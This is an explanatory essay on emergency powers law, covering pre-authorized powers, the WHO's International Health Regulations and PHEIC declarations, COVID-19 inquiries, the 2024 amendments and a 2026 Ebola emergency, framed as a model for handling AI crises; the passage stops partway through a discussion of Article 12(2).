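# Pandemic emergency law as a model for AI crises: from the International Health Regulations to the COVID-19 inquiries

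## Emergency powers granted before a crisis

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only while an exceptional danger lasts. They let ministers and officials do things that ordinary law forbids or leaves to a legislature, such as shutting businesses, keeping people in their homes or changing a statute by order. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* explains that such regimes can include a shift of power from one part of the state to another and the option of suspending some human rights. Many countries write at least part of this law in advance, in a constitution or statute that grants powers for use when stated conditions arise. Such a grant is a pre-authorization. Emergency provisions have no standard design. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, scored constitutions on six elements of these provisions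 and sorted them into six clusters.

People concerned with AI study this body of law because they face a similar drafting problem. An AI system might cause or threaten severe harm, and ordinary procedures might be too slow to contain it. During COVID-19, many governments used emergency powers at the same time against a fast-moving danger that experts at first understood poorly. Courts and official inquiries have since reviewed what those governments did.

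### Why states legislate early

The obvious reason to grant emergency powers in advance is speed. A bill normally takes months to pass, and in some emergencies the legislature cannot meet at all. During the global financial crisis, New Zealand's government urgently needed to guarantee deposits while Parliament was not sitting. Ministers relied on a general public finance statute from 1989, and this led to lasting difficulties. McLean (2022) gives this example in *The Legal Framework for Emergencies in Aotearoa New Zealand*, a study paper for the Law Commission, the public body that advises the country on law reform.

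The other reason is that laws written during a crisis tend to put weak limits on the power they grant. After the 2010 Canterbury earthquake, New Zealand's Parliament took an emergency bill through every stage in a single day, and no committee examined it. The Act let the government modify other statutes by order, gave those orders the force of an Act of Parliament and barred the courts from questioning the ministerial recommendations behind them. By contrast, Parliament considered the Epidemic Preparedness Act 2006 at much greater length and passed it unanimously. McLean concludes that more emergency rules should go into permanent law, where the public has time to comment on them.

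A reasonable objection to granting emergency powers in advance is that they remain available to every later government, including ones with other purposes. New Zealand passed its Public Safety Conservation Act in 1932, during the Depression. Governments used its regulation-making powers in 1939, at the outbreak of war, and again in 1951 to suppress industrial action. A 1948 law on economic stabilisation was used to impose a national wage and price freeze in 1982. Parliament repealed both Acts in 1987. But both had left the Prime Minister to judge whether emergency powers were justified, so they are stronger evidence against loose drafting than against early drafting.

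### Four legal routes in 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, governments had to find a legal basis for their responses. *States of Emergencies* (Versteeg and Ginsburg, 2020) sorts these legal bases into three broad categories, which are the first three in this list. The fourth covers governments that acted before they had clear authority.

1. A constitutional state of emergency: the government invokes a clause of the constitution that unlocks special measures for a limited time, as Spain did.
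2. A standing statute: ministers or officials use existing law on infectious disease, public health or disasters, as the United States largely did.
3. A new statute passed in days: the legislature writes fresh powers for this particular emergency, as the United Kingdom's did alongside older laws.
4. Action first, legal cover later: the government gives orders and the legal basis catches up, as happened in part with New Zealand's first lockdown.

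Many countries combined existing emergency powers with new ones. France first relied on its public health code, then on 23 March 2020 created a new "state of sanitary emergency" specific to health threats, as *Global Political Logics and Mainstream Discourses on Illness* recounts. In China, according to *A study of Chinese law on restricting personal liberty*, local governments frequently imposed restrictions with no statutory basis.

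Only constitutional clauses and standing statutes grant emergency powers before a crisis. Governments turn to new statutes and retroactive legal cover when existing law is missing, doubtful or too narrow, and they can keep improvising for a long time. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* found that governments were still introducing new measures with little or no notice a year after the initial outbreak.

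### Three theories of emergency power

Legal scholars have long argued about whether law can govern an emergency. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides them into legalists, who want to keep every response within the law and constrain emergency powers, and extralegalists, who think a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law.

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, distinguished two models of emergency powers, and later writers still use the distinction. In the constitutional model, the constitution provides for a special regime. In the legislative model, the legislature passes an ordinary statute that delegates special, temporary powers to the executive and then supervises their use, with the courts in a secondary role. They observed that established democracies mostly use the legislative model and leave their constitutional emergency clauses unused.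 Its advantage is that normal institutions keep running. The main objection is that an emergency statute looks like any other statute, so nothing forces it to end when the danger passes. The New Zealand law of 1932 is an example of what can follow. Arribas (2024), in *Regulating European Emergency Powers*, compared the two models for the European Union and judged the constitutional one legally feasible and more desirable.

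*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposes a much stricter timetable. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for at most two weeks if it is not. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require sixty percent of the votes, the two after that seventy percent, and every later extension eighty percent. Ackerman called this the "supermajoritarian escalator". Each vote forces a new debate about whether the emergency is still necessary, and a smaller and smaller minority can end it. A president who knows that extensions will become harder to win also has a reason to use the powers sparingly.

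The escalator's schedule is based on how quickly panic fades, but the danger may last longer. Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional terrorist attacks, where the government's main task is to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, and he conceded that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. A country that started the clock for COVID-19 in mid-March 2020 would have reached the eighty percent stage that autumn, before mass vaccination began, and just over a fifth of its legislators could then have ended every emergency measure. Defenders could answer that seven months is long enough to pass an ordinary public health law. That may be right, but the escalator then works only if the legislature passes one in that time.

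Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, started from the premise that governments in a real crisis will do what they think necessary whatever the constitution says, and that if the law accommodates them, the exceptional measures will probably spread into normal times. He concluded that the law should not accommodate them, and that officials who believe they must break it should do so openly and take the risk. The public, directly or through its representatives, would then decide whether to ratify what they did or let them face the consequences, which might include resignation, civil suits or prosecution.

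Gross's best illustration comes from the United States' hostilities with France. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little followed the order and seized a Danish-flagged vessel coming out of France. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a presidential instruction could not make an illegal seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him, so he was spared the loss without anyone having to interpret the statute more broadly to make the seizure lawful.

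Ackerman replied that once officials treat lawlessness as a virtue, it may escalate beyond anyone's control, because a government that has dropped the rules has every reason to keep the public frightened. Gross also acknowledged that the American government now indemnifies its officials almost automatically when citizens sue them for violating constitutional rights, which greatly weakens the threat of being held to account. Gross limited the model to violent crises and set aside natural disasters and economic crises, a narrower scope than its later use might suggest. The model also depends on candour, so it doesn't support a government that acts without authority and insists that it had the authority all along.

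Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected to the "season for talk of leaving the Constitution behind". The pandemic later provided some evidence for their position. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, studied the first months of COVID-19 and argued that checks by other institutions are likely to produce more legitimate and better-reasoned responses than an executive acting alone, especially when nobody knows what the best response is. Courts, legislatures and regional governments had continued to restrain executives in many countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such checks vanish in a crisis.

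### Triggers, sunset clauses and limits on rights

A trigger is the condition or decision that switches pre-authorized powers on. Its wording determines who decides, on what evidence, and what must happen next. Under New Zealand's main civil defence statute, a minister may declare a national emergency when it appears that one has occurred or may occur and that it is likely to exceed local resources. Parliament must then meet within seven days. The country's hazardous substances law is far looser. The minister can declare a special emergency on a minimal legal test, without specialist advice, a time limit or reference to Parliament. The same law usefully lets officials act for 48 hours before any declaration. A trigger can also be a decision made outside the country. In practice, New Zealand's petroleum emergency law responds to decisions made under an international energy agreement.

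Drafters can set the threshold for activating emergency powers too high as well as too low. An epidemic notice is the formal step that activates New Zealand's dormant epidemic powers. The test for issuing one counts disruption caused by the disease but not disruption caused by the government's countermeasures. Under a strict reading, a government whose early action succeeds could fail this test.

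A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, so how much it protects depends on how hard renewal is. Ackerman pointed out in 2004 that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration could last no more than a year, but a simple majority could renew it indefinitely. A commentary from Temple University argues that controls on emergencies in the United States have weakened to the point that presidents renew emergencies routinely.

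Proportionality is the legal test that a measure must restrict rights no more than its purpose requires. Courts ask the government for evidence, but early in a pandemic there is little beyond modelling and worst-case scenarios. The precautionary principle gives special weight to the possibility of catastrophe when the science is unsettled, and can conflict with proportionality. McLean treats precaution as part of the proportionality calculation, so that thin evidence can justify a severe measure at the start. The justification therefore needs to be reassessed as the evidence improves.

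Derogation, by which a state formally suspends some of its obligations under a human rights treaty, goes further than limiting a right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on civil liberties, allows it only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency and give formal notice of the derogation. Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Even then, the state cannot suspend some protections, including the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective criminal penalties. Many pandemic measures need no derogation, because the Covenant already permits limits on certain rights to protect public health. The difference between limiting a right and suspending it mattered a good deal in some court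 cases about lockdowns.

### The New Zealand checklist

McLean's paper turns these ideas into something close to a drafting checklist. Much of it comes from 2016 and 2020 reports by the Regulations Review Committee, the parliamentary committee that scrutinises ministers' rule-making. McLean endorsed and extended the committee's principles. The paper's views are McLean's and not necessarily the Law Commission's.

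- Emergency powers last no longer than the emergency reasonably requires. One-off statutes carry a sunset clause, and standing powers go dormant again when the state of emergency ends.
- Parliament's existing committees examine emergency bills for as long as circumstances allow, and the important rules go into the statute itself.
- Ministers' orders keep the rank of secondary legislation, which means that Parliament can disallow them and courts can always review them.
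- A power to change Acts of Parliament by order names the Acts it covers and ideally applies only where a change is "likely to be necessary". Constitutional and electoral law, the Bill of Rights, judicial review and safeguards on detention stay out of reach.
- The responsible minister reports to Parliament every year on how the government has used its powers.
- Drafters take account of international standards, including human rights treaties and the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states and the World Health Organization (WHO) handle the international spread of disease.
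- Planning for recovery starts on the first day, with communities taking part in decisions.
- The government reviews its emergency rules afterwards, while people still remember which ones they needed.

McLean would add to these a duty, adapted from a 2021 law in the Australian state of Victoria, to publish the justification for an order, its effect on rights and the advice behind it within seven days. Controls should also be stricter the more an order restricts daily life and the less say Parliament has had in it. Compliance is the weak point, since New Zealand's Parliament has passed every one of its one-off emergency statutes under urgency, and no Parliament has fully followed the committee's advice on scrutiny. McLean therefore prefers that the careful work be done before an emergency, without the time pressure.

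### Five questions for a real emergency

COVID-19 and later outbreaks put these designs to work at the WHO and in countries as different as the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Spain, Hungary and the United States. Some people would judge the results by speed and effectiveness alone, and McLean acknowledges the argument that in March 2020 these mattered more than strict legality. The legal basis came to matter more as restrictions dragged on and public trust wore thin. A fair test has to cover both, and the same five questions apply in every case:

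1. Did the power exist? The answer depends on what the law allowed on the day the government needed it, and sometimes on what a court decided much later.
2. Did those who held it use it in time? A perfectly drafted power is worth little if its holder waits for certainty.
3. Did it stay within its purpose? Governments can stretch a health power to cover other policies, or apply it more harshly than health requires.
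4. Did it end? A formal expiry date is only part of the answer, since emergency rules can pass into permanent law under another name.
5. Did anyone correct the errors? Courts, legislatures and inquiries can all do this, but a ruling that arrives after a lockdown has ended helps the people it confined only if it brings compensation, cancelled fines or a better law for the next emergency.

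## The WHO declaration on COVID-19 and what governments did with it

International law had its own pre-authorized emergency procedure before COVID-19. It allowed the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which he did on 30 January 2020. The declaration alerted governments and gave them advice, but it did not empower the WHO to close a border or confine anyone. Any further action depended on national governments, most of which did little until March.

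### From a list of diseases to a general test

By the 1990s the International Health Regulations, adopted in 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Member states agreed in 1995 to revise them, but progress was slow until 2003, when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread to 29 countries and territories. SARS was new, so the Regulations did not require governments to report it. It infected 8,096 people, killed 774 and caused economic losses of roughly 60 billion dollars. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted new Regulations, which took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 states.

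WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* replaced the list with a general test. They define a disease as any illness or medical condition, whatever its source, that "presents or could present significant harm to humans". Unlike a list, this definition can cover a previously unknown pathogen. But someone now has to judge whether an event is serious enough, which takes time and can lead to disagreement.

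The drafters were also responding to SARS, a virus that was unusually easy to contain. People did not pass it on until several days after their symptoms began, so screening and isolation could stop it. Experts knew at the time that a virus that spread before symptoms appeared would be much deadlier, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19*, published in May 2021. The Panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, investigated the global response at the request of the WHO's member states. It noted that the 2005 text could have let the WHO act immediately and independently, but instead added conditions the Director-General had to meet before acting.

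### How an event becomes an international emergency

The procedure in force in 2020 ran as follows.

1. National officials assess the event. They have 48 hours for an urgent report, and they use a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations that asks four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? Two positive answers make the event notifiable. SARS, smallpox, polio and new subtypes of influenza qualify automatically.
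2. The state notifies the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through a national office that must be reachable at all times. It then keeps supplying case numbers, laboratory results and other details.
3. The WHO may also pick up reports from elsewhere, such as the press or another government. Before acting on them it must try to verify them with the state concerned, which has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state declines an offer of collaboration, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the size of the risk justifies it.
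4. The Director-General considers whether the event meets the definition of a PHEIC, which has three parts. The event must be extraordinary, it must put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and it must potentially require a coordinated international response.
5. The Director-General consults the affected state. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the next step concerns only what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the declaration itself goes to the experts as well.
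6. The Emergency Committee, whose members the Director-General picks from a standing roster, gives its views. The affected state may present its case but cannot postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final decision.
7. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time.
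8. Governments decide what to do. Article 43 lets them go further than the WHO advises if they rely on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no reasonable alternative would interfere less with traffic or intrude less on people. A government that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours of starting. It must review the measure within three months.

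These rules are binding, but the Regulations contain no fine, suspension or other sanction for a state that breaks them. The WHO may ask the state to reconsider a travel ban, and an affected state may ask for consultations. Article 56 then requires the two states to negotiate. They may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, and arbitration is compulsory only for states that have accepted it. A dispute between the WHO and a state goes to the Health Assembly, which is made up of the member states.

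A government with a new outbreak has a legal duty to report it early, but doing so may bring trade and travel bans that Article 43 can do little to prevent. Perhaps to encourage reporting, the Regulations generally bar the WHO from sharing a state's notification with other governments until the Director-General declares an emergency, the WHO confirms international spread, or one of a few other conditions is met. The same rule can leave other governments unaware of the outbreak during the days when a warning would help them most.

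The three-month limit is also weaker than it looks, because only the recommendations expire. The emergency itself lasts until the Director-General ends it, which for COVID-19 happened in May 2023.

### Earlier emergencies and an uneven test

Before COVID-19, the WHO had declared five PHEICs: H1N1 influenza in 2009, polio and the West African Ebola epidemic in 2014, Zika in 2016, and another Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019. The West African declaration did the most damage to the system's reputation. It came in August 2014, nearly six months after the WHO country office's first report from Guinea, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

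Emergency Committees do not seem to have interpreted the three-part definition of a PHEIC consistently. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a 2025 study, examined 101 statements that ten committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher coded the statements by hand, and the team then agreed on the themes.

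The committees were inconsistent about human-to-human transmission, for example. The H1N1 committee supported a declaration at its first meeting, on 25 April 2009, while admitting gaps in its information. The committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus, advised against one, partly because nobody had established that the virus was spreading between people. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee knew that the virus was spreading between people but still did not recommend a declaration at its first meeting.

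The committee's handling of the Congolese Ebola outbreak was odder still. It met three times without recommending a declaration, even though it accepted that cases in Uganda "constitute international spread of disease". At one of those meetings it called the outbreak extraordinary but thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. About a month after the third meeting it recommended a declaration, citing the first case in Goma, a city of two million people. Members also hoped a declaration would make the world "take notice", which is not one of the criteria for one.

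The definition covers events that potentially require a coordinated international response, so a committee can reasonably consider whether an announcement would help or would only set off travel bans. The study relied on published statements, but the committees deliberated in private, so it is better evidence that they explained their decisions badly than that they made bad decisions. Mullen and colleagues, whose earlier analysis the study extends, read 66 statements and found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met.

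Explanations have since improved. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the committee on mpox in 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance. It did not recommend declaring an emergency, but the Director-General declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on whether to do so.

### From Wuhan's hospitals to the word "pandemic"

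The first alert over COVID-19 came quickly. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. By the end of that day the WHO had learned of the outbreak by three routes, none of them a formal notification from China under the 24-hour rule. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reconstructed these routes from published studies, interviews, government submissions and internal WHO documents. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen the press coverage and emailed the WHO to ask for details. The WHO's scanning system had found a translation of the coverage on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks. The WHO's office in China had noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission reporting 27 cases.

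The WHO asked for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases that day, and it alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese scientists had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but a complete sequence did not become public until 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and Japan reported a case three days later. Chinese experts did not say publicly until 20 January that the virus was passing between people and that health workers had caught it.

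The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. During the meeting, China locked down Wuhan, where the outbreak had started, and the reported toll reached 830 cases and 25 deaths. The committee split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. In its statement, it complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, which had no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency, although he had the legal power to do so, as his later decision on mpox showed. He travelled to China, and the committee met again the following week.

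This time the committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one on 30 January. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee thought it "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk. It did not recommend travel restrictions.

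As the virus spread through February, many people pressed the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. The Regulations did not then contain the word, so using it could not trigger any powers or duties beyond those the January declaration had triggered. The WHO adopted the word on 11 March, when 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases, and said it was as alarmed by the level of inaction as by the spread of the disease. States gave the word a legal meaning in the 2024 amendments to the Regulations.

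### What the 2021 reviews found

The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, a little over a week before the declaration, but it was more critical of the WHO's advice in the preceding weeks. The WHO had warned that human-to-human transmission was possible and had told health workers how to protect themselves, but it based its advice on the balance of evidence, as its principles required. The Panel thought the WHO should have applied the precautionary principle and told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until the evidence showed otherwise. It described the Regulations as "a conservative instrument" that holds back rapid action, with confidentiality and verification steps that are far slower than the spread of such a virus.

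The Panel was even more critical of what followed the declaration, calling February 2020 a "lost month". Only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. The Panel said the others delayed because they did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the threat's severity remained uncertain.

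Waiting did harm that governments could have foreseen. In early February the WHO warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. By March the estimated gap between demand and manufacturing capacity was 40 percent, and by April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies.

The Panel studied 28 countries from different regions, chosen to represent the best, worst and median death rates, to see what separated good responses from bad ones. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam had pursued what the Panel called aggressive containment, mostly through a central body with clear authority. The countries with the poorest results had denied the danger, acted late and devalued scientific advice. Because the Panel picked its cases by their outcomes, it could easily have found good leadership wherever deaths were low. The claim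 that acting early helped is more convincing, since it follows from how fast the virus multiplied.

The IHR Review Committee, a group of outside experts whom the Director-General convened under the Regulations to examine how they had worked, also reported in May 2021. It was less critical of the Regulations themselves. It considered most of the rules sound, but thought that many countries had applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or had deliberately ignored them. It also thought that the WHO had not fully used its existing powers.

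Before either body called for change, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had issued 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and governments had never carried out most of their recommendations.

### Preparedness scores and travel bans

Governments might have failed to act because they lacked the means. The Regulations require every state to build a minimum capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and states score themselves on it each year. The global average before the pandemic was 64 out of 100. Outside experts had also assessed capacity in 98 countries through the voluntary Joint External Evaluation, and the Global Health Security Index ranked countries independently.

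None of the three measures predicted how well countries would do in the pandemic. The Panel used one comparison, adapted from work by Sawyer Crosby and colleagues, of Joint External Evaluation scores with age-adjusted reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in the 50 days after each country's first death. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, but it scored zero on the component for public confidence in government, which meant that fewer than a quarter of people had such confidence. The Panel concluded that the measures had missed political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

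That conclusion may be right, but reported deaths are an unreliable measure. A country that tests few people reports few deaths, so weak health systems can look better than they were. The comparison also covers only 50 days of a pandemic that lasted years. It shows that a high score did not guarantee a good outcome, but not that laboratories and trained staff made no difference.

Governments restricted travel more than the WHO advised. The day after the declaration, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Article 43 permits such measures under certain conditions, so a ban can be lawful even if the WHO has not recommended it. It is often hard to tell whether a state has followed the WHO's advice. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that Worsnop and colleagues reviewed the travel and trade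 recommendations in every committee statement from April 2009 to April 2023, and found many of them difficult to interpret and to connect with what the Regulations require.

Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), by the legal researcher Reza Khabook, summarises studies of past outbreaks and concludes that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease without preventing it, and do little unless combined with testing, contact tracing and distancing. Delay can still be useful. The early responders in the Panel's review acted to gain time, and used it to learn from what was happening in Wuhan. A government that closed its border in February and prepared its hospitals made better use of the warning than one that followed the travel advice but did nothing else to prepare.

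### A late alarm or an ignored one

The two competing explanations of what went wrong are that the WHO's declaration came too late and was too blunt to be useful, and that it was clear enough but governments ignored it.

The dates support the view that governments ignored the declaration. If the Panel is right that it should have come on 22 January, it was eight days late. Another 41 days passed before the WHO used the word "pandemic", and a large number of countries took no concerted action in that time. Those governments would probably not have acted if the declaration had come eight days sooner. Every government received the same declaration on the same day and some acted on it at once, so the difference lay in the countries themselves. Many of those that acted at once were in East and South-East Asia, where SARS had led governments to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak.

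Counting days understates the harm of the earlier delay, because an epidemic is easiest to stop when it is smallest. The strongest criticism of the WHO is that it did not tell countries in the first three weeks of January to assume that the virus was spreading between people, which it could have done without declaring an emergency.

The complaint that the PHEIC was blunt also has more force than the chronology alone suggests. The declaration was the same whether a disease threatened one region or was about to reach every country. It was the highest alert the WHO could issue, but the Panel found that this was apparently not understood. The confusion was partly excusable, because when COVID-19 became a PHEIC, polio and the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo already were, and neither had required most governments to change anything at home. A health minister in Europe or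 Latin America could reasonably have taken the January announcement for another distant emergency.

Events after 11 March seem to confirm this, since many governments acted only once the WHO had called COVID-19 a pandemic, a term they recognised but which had no legal effect. By then, some also had widespread cases at home and hospitals filling with severely ill patients, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the word itself.

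On balance, government inaction explains more of the failure than the timing of the PHEIC declaration does, and the design of the PHEIC system made inaction easy. A declaration did not oblige governments to convene ministers or check their stocks of protective equipment. Article 43 required states to give reasons for doing more than the WHO advised, but no provision required them to give reasons for doing less.

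Research on the COVID-19 period, reported on Völkerrechtsblog, found that governments later relied on the declaration to justify restrictions, that executive decrees routinely invoked it, and that national courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful and proportionate. Khabook describes this as de facto authority, because the declaration is influential in practice although it is formally only advisory. Many states cited it even though they had no duty to write it into their own law or link it to their emergency powers.

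This suggests that governments did not simply ignore the WHO, but they still lost a month. A decree that cites the declaration shows how a government defended its decision. It is much weaker evidence that the declaration prompted the decision, especially where the decree came weeks later. The declaration was also useful to courts, because a judge with little epidemiological evidence could cite a formal finding, by a body outside the government, that the danger was real. But the finding did not help the judge decide whether a particular curfew or closure went too far, because the WHO had left those choices to each state.

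## The revised Regulations and the 2026 Ebola emergency

After COVID-19, member states rewrote parts of the International Health Regulations. The United States began the process in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals, and governments eventually made more than 300 submissions. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They were first tested less than eight months later, on 17 May 2026, when WHO Director-General Tedros declared an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a PHEIC. He was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before any committee of experts had met.

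### What the 2024 amendments added

The most visible addition is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the definition. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
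2. It exceeds what health systems in those states can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international coordination, with the whole of government and the whole of society taking part.

All four conditions must hold, but for the first three a high risk is enough, so the Director-General does not have to wait for hospitals to fill. The procedure is the same as for a PHEIC.

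The pandemic emergency is a level above a PHEIC, whereas the COVID-19 committee had wanted an intermediate alert below one. Governments considered an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC, but rejected it. Moving from a PHEIC to a pandemic emergency adds hardly any powers or duties, because most of the relevant rules apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency". The higher level serves mainly as a signal, as the word "pandemic" did in March 2020.

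Each state must now designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations at home. The 2005 text required only an office for communicating with the WHO.

Other changes concern vaccines, tests, treatments and protective equipment, which poorer countries had struggled to obtain during COVID-19. The WHO must work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" during an emergency. The Director-General must publish assessments of what countries need and what is available, and support states that want to expand production. If a state asks for the technical file on a product and the manufacturer consents, the WHO must provide it within 30 days. States promise to help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

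A new committee of all the states parties will oversee implementation, meeting at least once every two years. It is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a non-punitive way, although the United States and the European Union had wanted a body more focused on compliance.

Two smaller edits concern information sharing, which was too slow in January 2020. Both change "may" to "should", which strengthens the expectation without creating a firm duty. If a state declines to collaborate over a sufficiently serious event, the WHO should now tell other governments what it knows. A state that lacks the information to assess an event should now keep the WHO advised.

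### What they left alone

Temporary recommendations are still only advice. The only change to Article 43, which covers measures that go further than the WHO advises, allows the Director-General to facilitate talks between the states concerned. The formal dispute procedure is unchanged, and no state had used it against another by June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024).

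A government that does nothing after a declaration still does not have to explain itself. In May 2026 the WHO tried to narrow this gap by asking every state to report quarterly on how it was implementing the Ebola recommendations, but that request was also a non-binding recommendation.

### The states that opted out

Amendments to the Regulations bind every state party automatically unless it rejects them by a deadline. Amendments adopted in 2022 had cut the time for rejection from eighteen months to ten. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The shorter deadline was meant to bring new rules into force sooner, but it probably delayed them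 in some countries.

The American objection was political. The government sent its formal rejection on 18 July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025), and Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Cullinan, 2025). Several members of Congress had feared a loss of sovereignty. The text gives that fear little support because states keep the right to make their own health laws, as the Congressional Research Service explained.

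The United States, which had been the WHO's largest single contributor, has also left the organization. The 2005 Regulations may still bind the country, since states can be parties to them without being WHO members, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. The rejections also create uncertainty, because if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, some governments will not have accepted that the category exists.

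### A treaty waiting for its annex

The Health Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025. It has no procedure of its own for declaring an emergency and relies on declarations under the Regulations, which would trigger duties for states that join the Agreement. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, describes the two instruments as complementary, but calls the universality and effectiveness of the amended Regulations "still a work in progress".

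The Agreement is further behind, because governments cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Under the annex, countries would supply samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiations on the annex appear to have been unfinished in May 2026, when Global Health Data Governance Watch's *Monthly global health data governance strategic brief* (2026) said to watch for a date for a special session of the Assembly. The Agreement was supposed to make a declaration more consequential, but it was not in force when the Ebola emergency began.

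### A declaration before the committee met

The outbreak was in Ituri, a province in north-eastern Congo where armed conflict had been getting worse since late 2025. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the text of the declaration, reports eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths as of 16 May. Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. Both patients had travelled from Congo and had no apparent link to each other.

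These numbers were small, but there were signs of a much larger outbreak. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and at least four health workers had died with symptoms that suggested a haemorrhagic fever. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared a PHEIC the next day, but found that the event was not a pandemic emergency. The WHO gave its reasons for each part of the PHEIC definition but did not say which of the four extra conditions for a pandemic emergency was missing. The most likely one is wide spread within several states, because Uganda then had only two cases, both in people who had come from Congo.

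The Emergency Committee met on 19 May and agreed with both findings. At a briefing the next day (WHO, 2026), Tedros said he had acted before it met "in view of the need for urgent action". By then, Congo had 51 confirmed cases, and the WHO knew of almost 600 suspected ones.

### Was the power new?

The text of Article 12(2) does not support Khabook's view, published on Völkerrechtsblog, that the speed of the declaration shows states applying a lesson of COVID-19 through rules they had spent years negotiating. The chronology may suggest that reading.

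The 2005 version refers to the state where the event "arises", and the amended version to the state or states where it "is occurring". Both versions keep the same order of steps, and in both the committee advises on "appropriate temporary recommendations" once the Director-General and the state agree.

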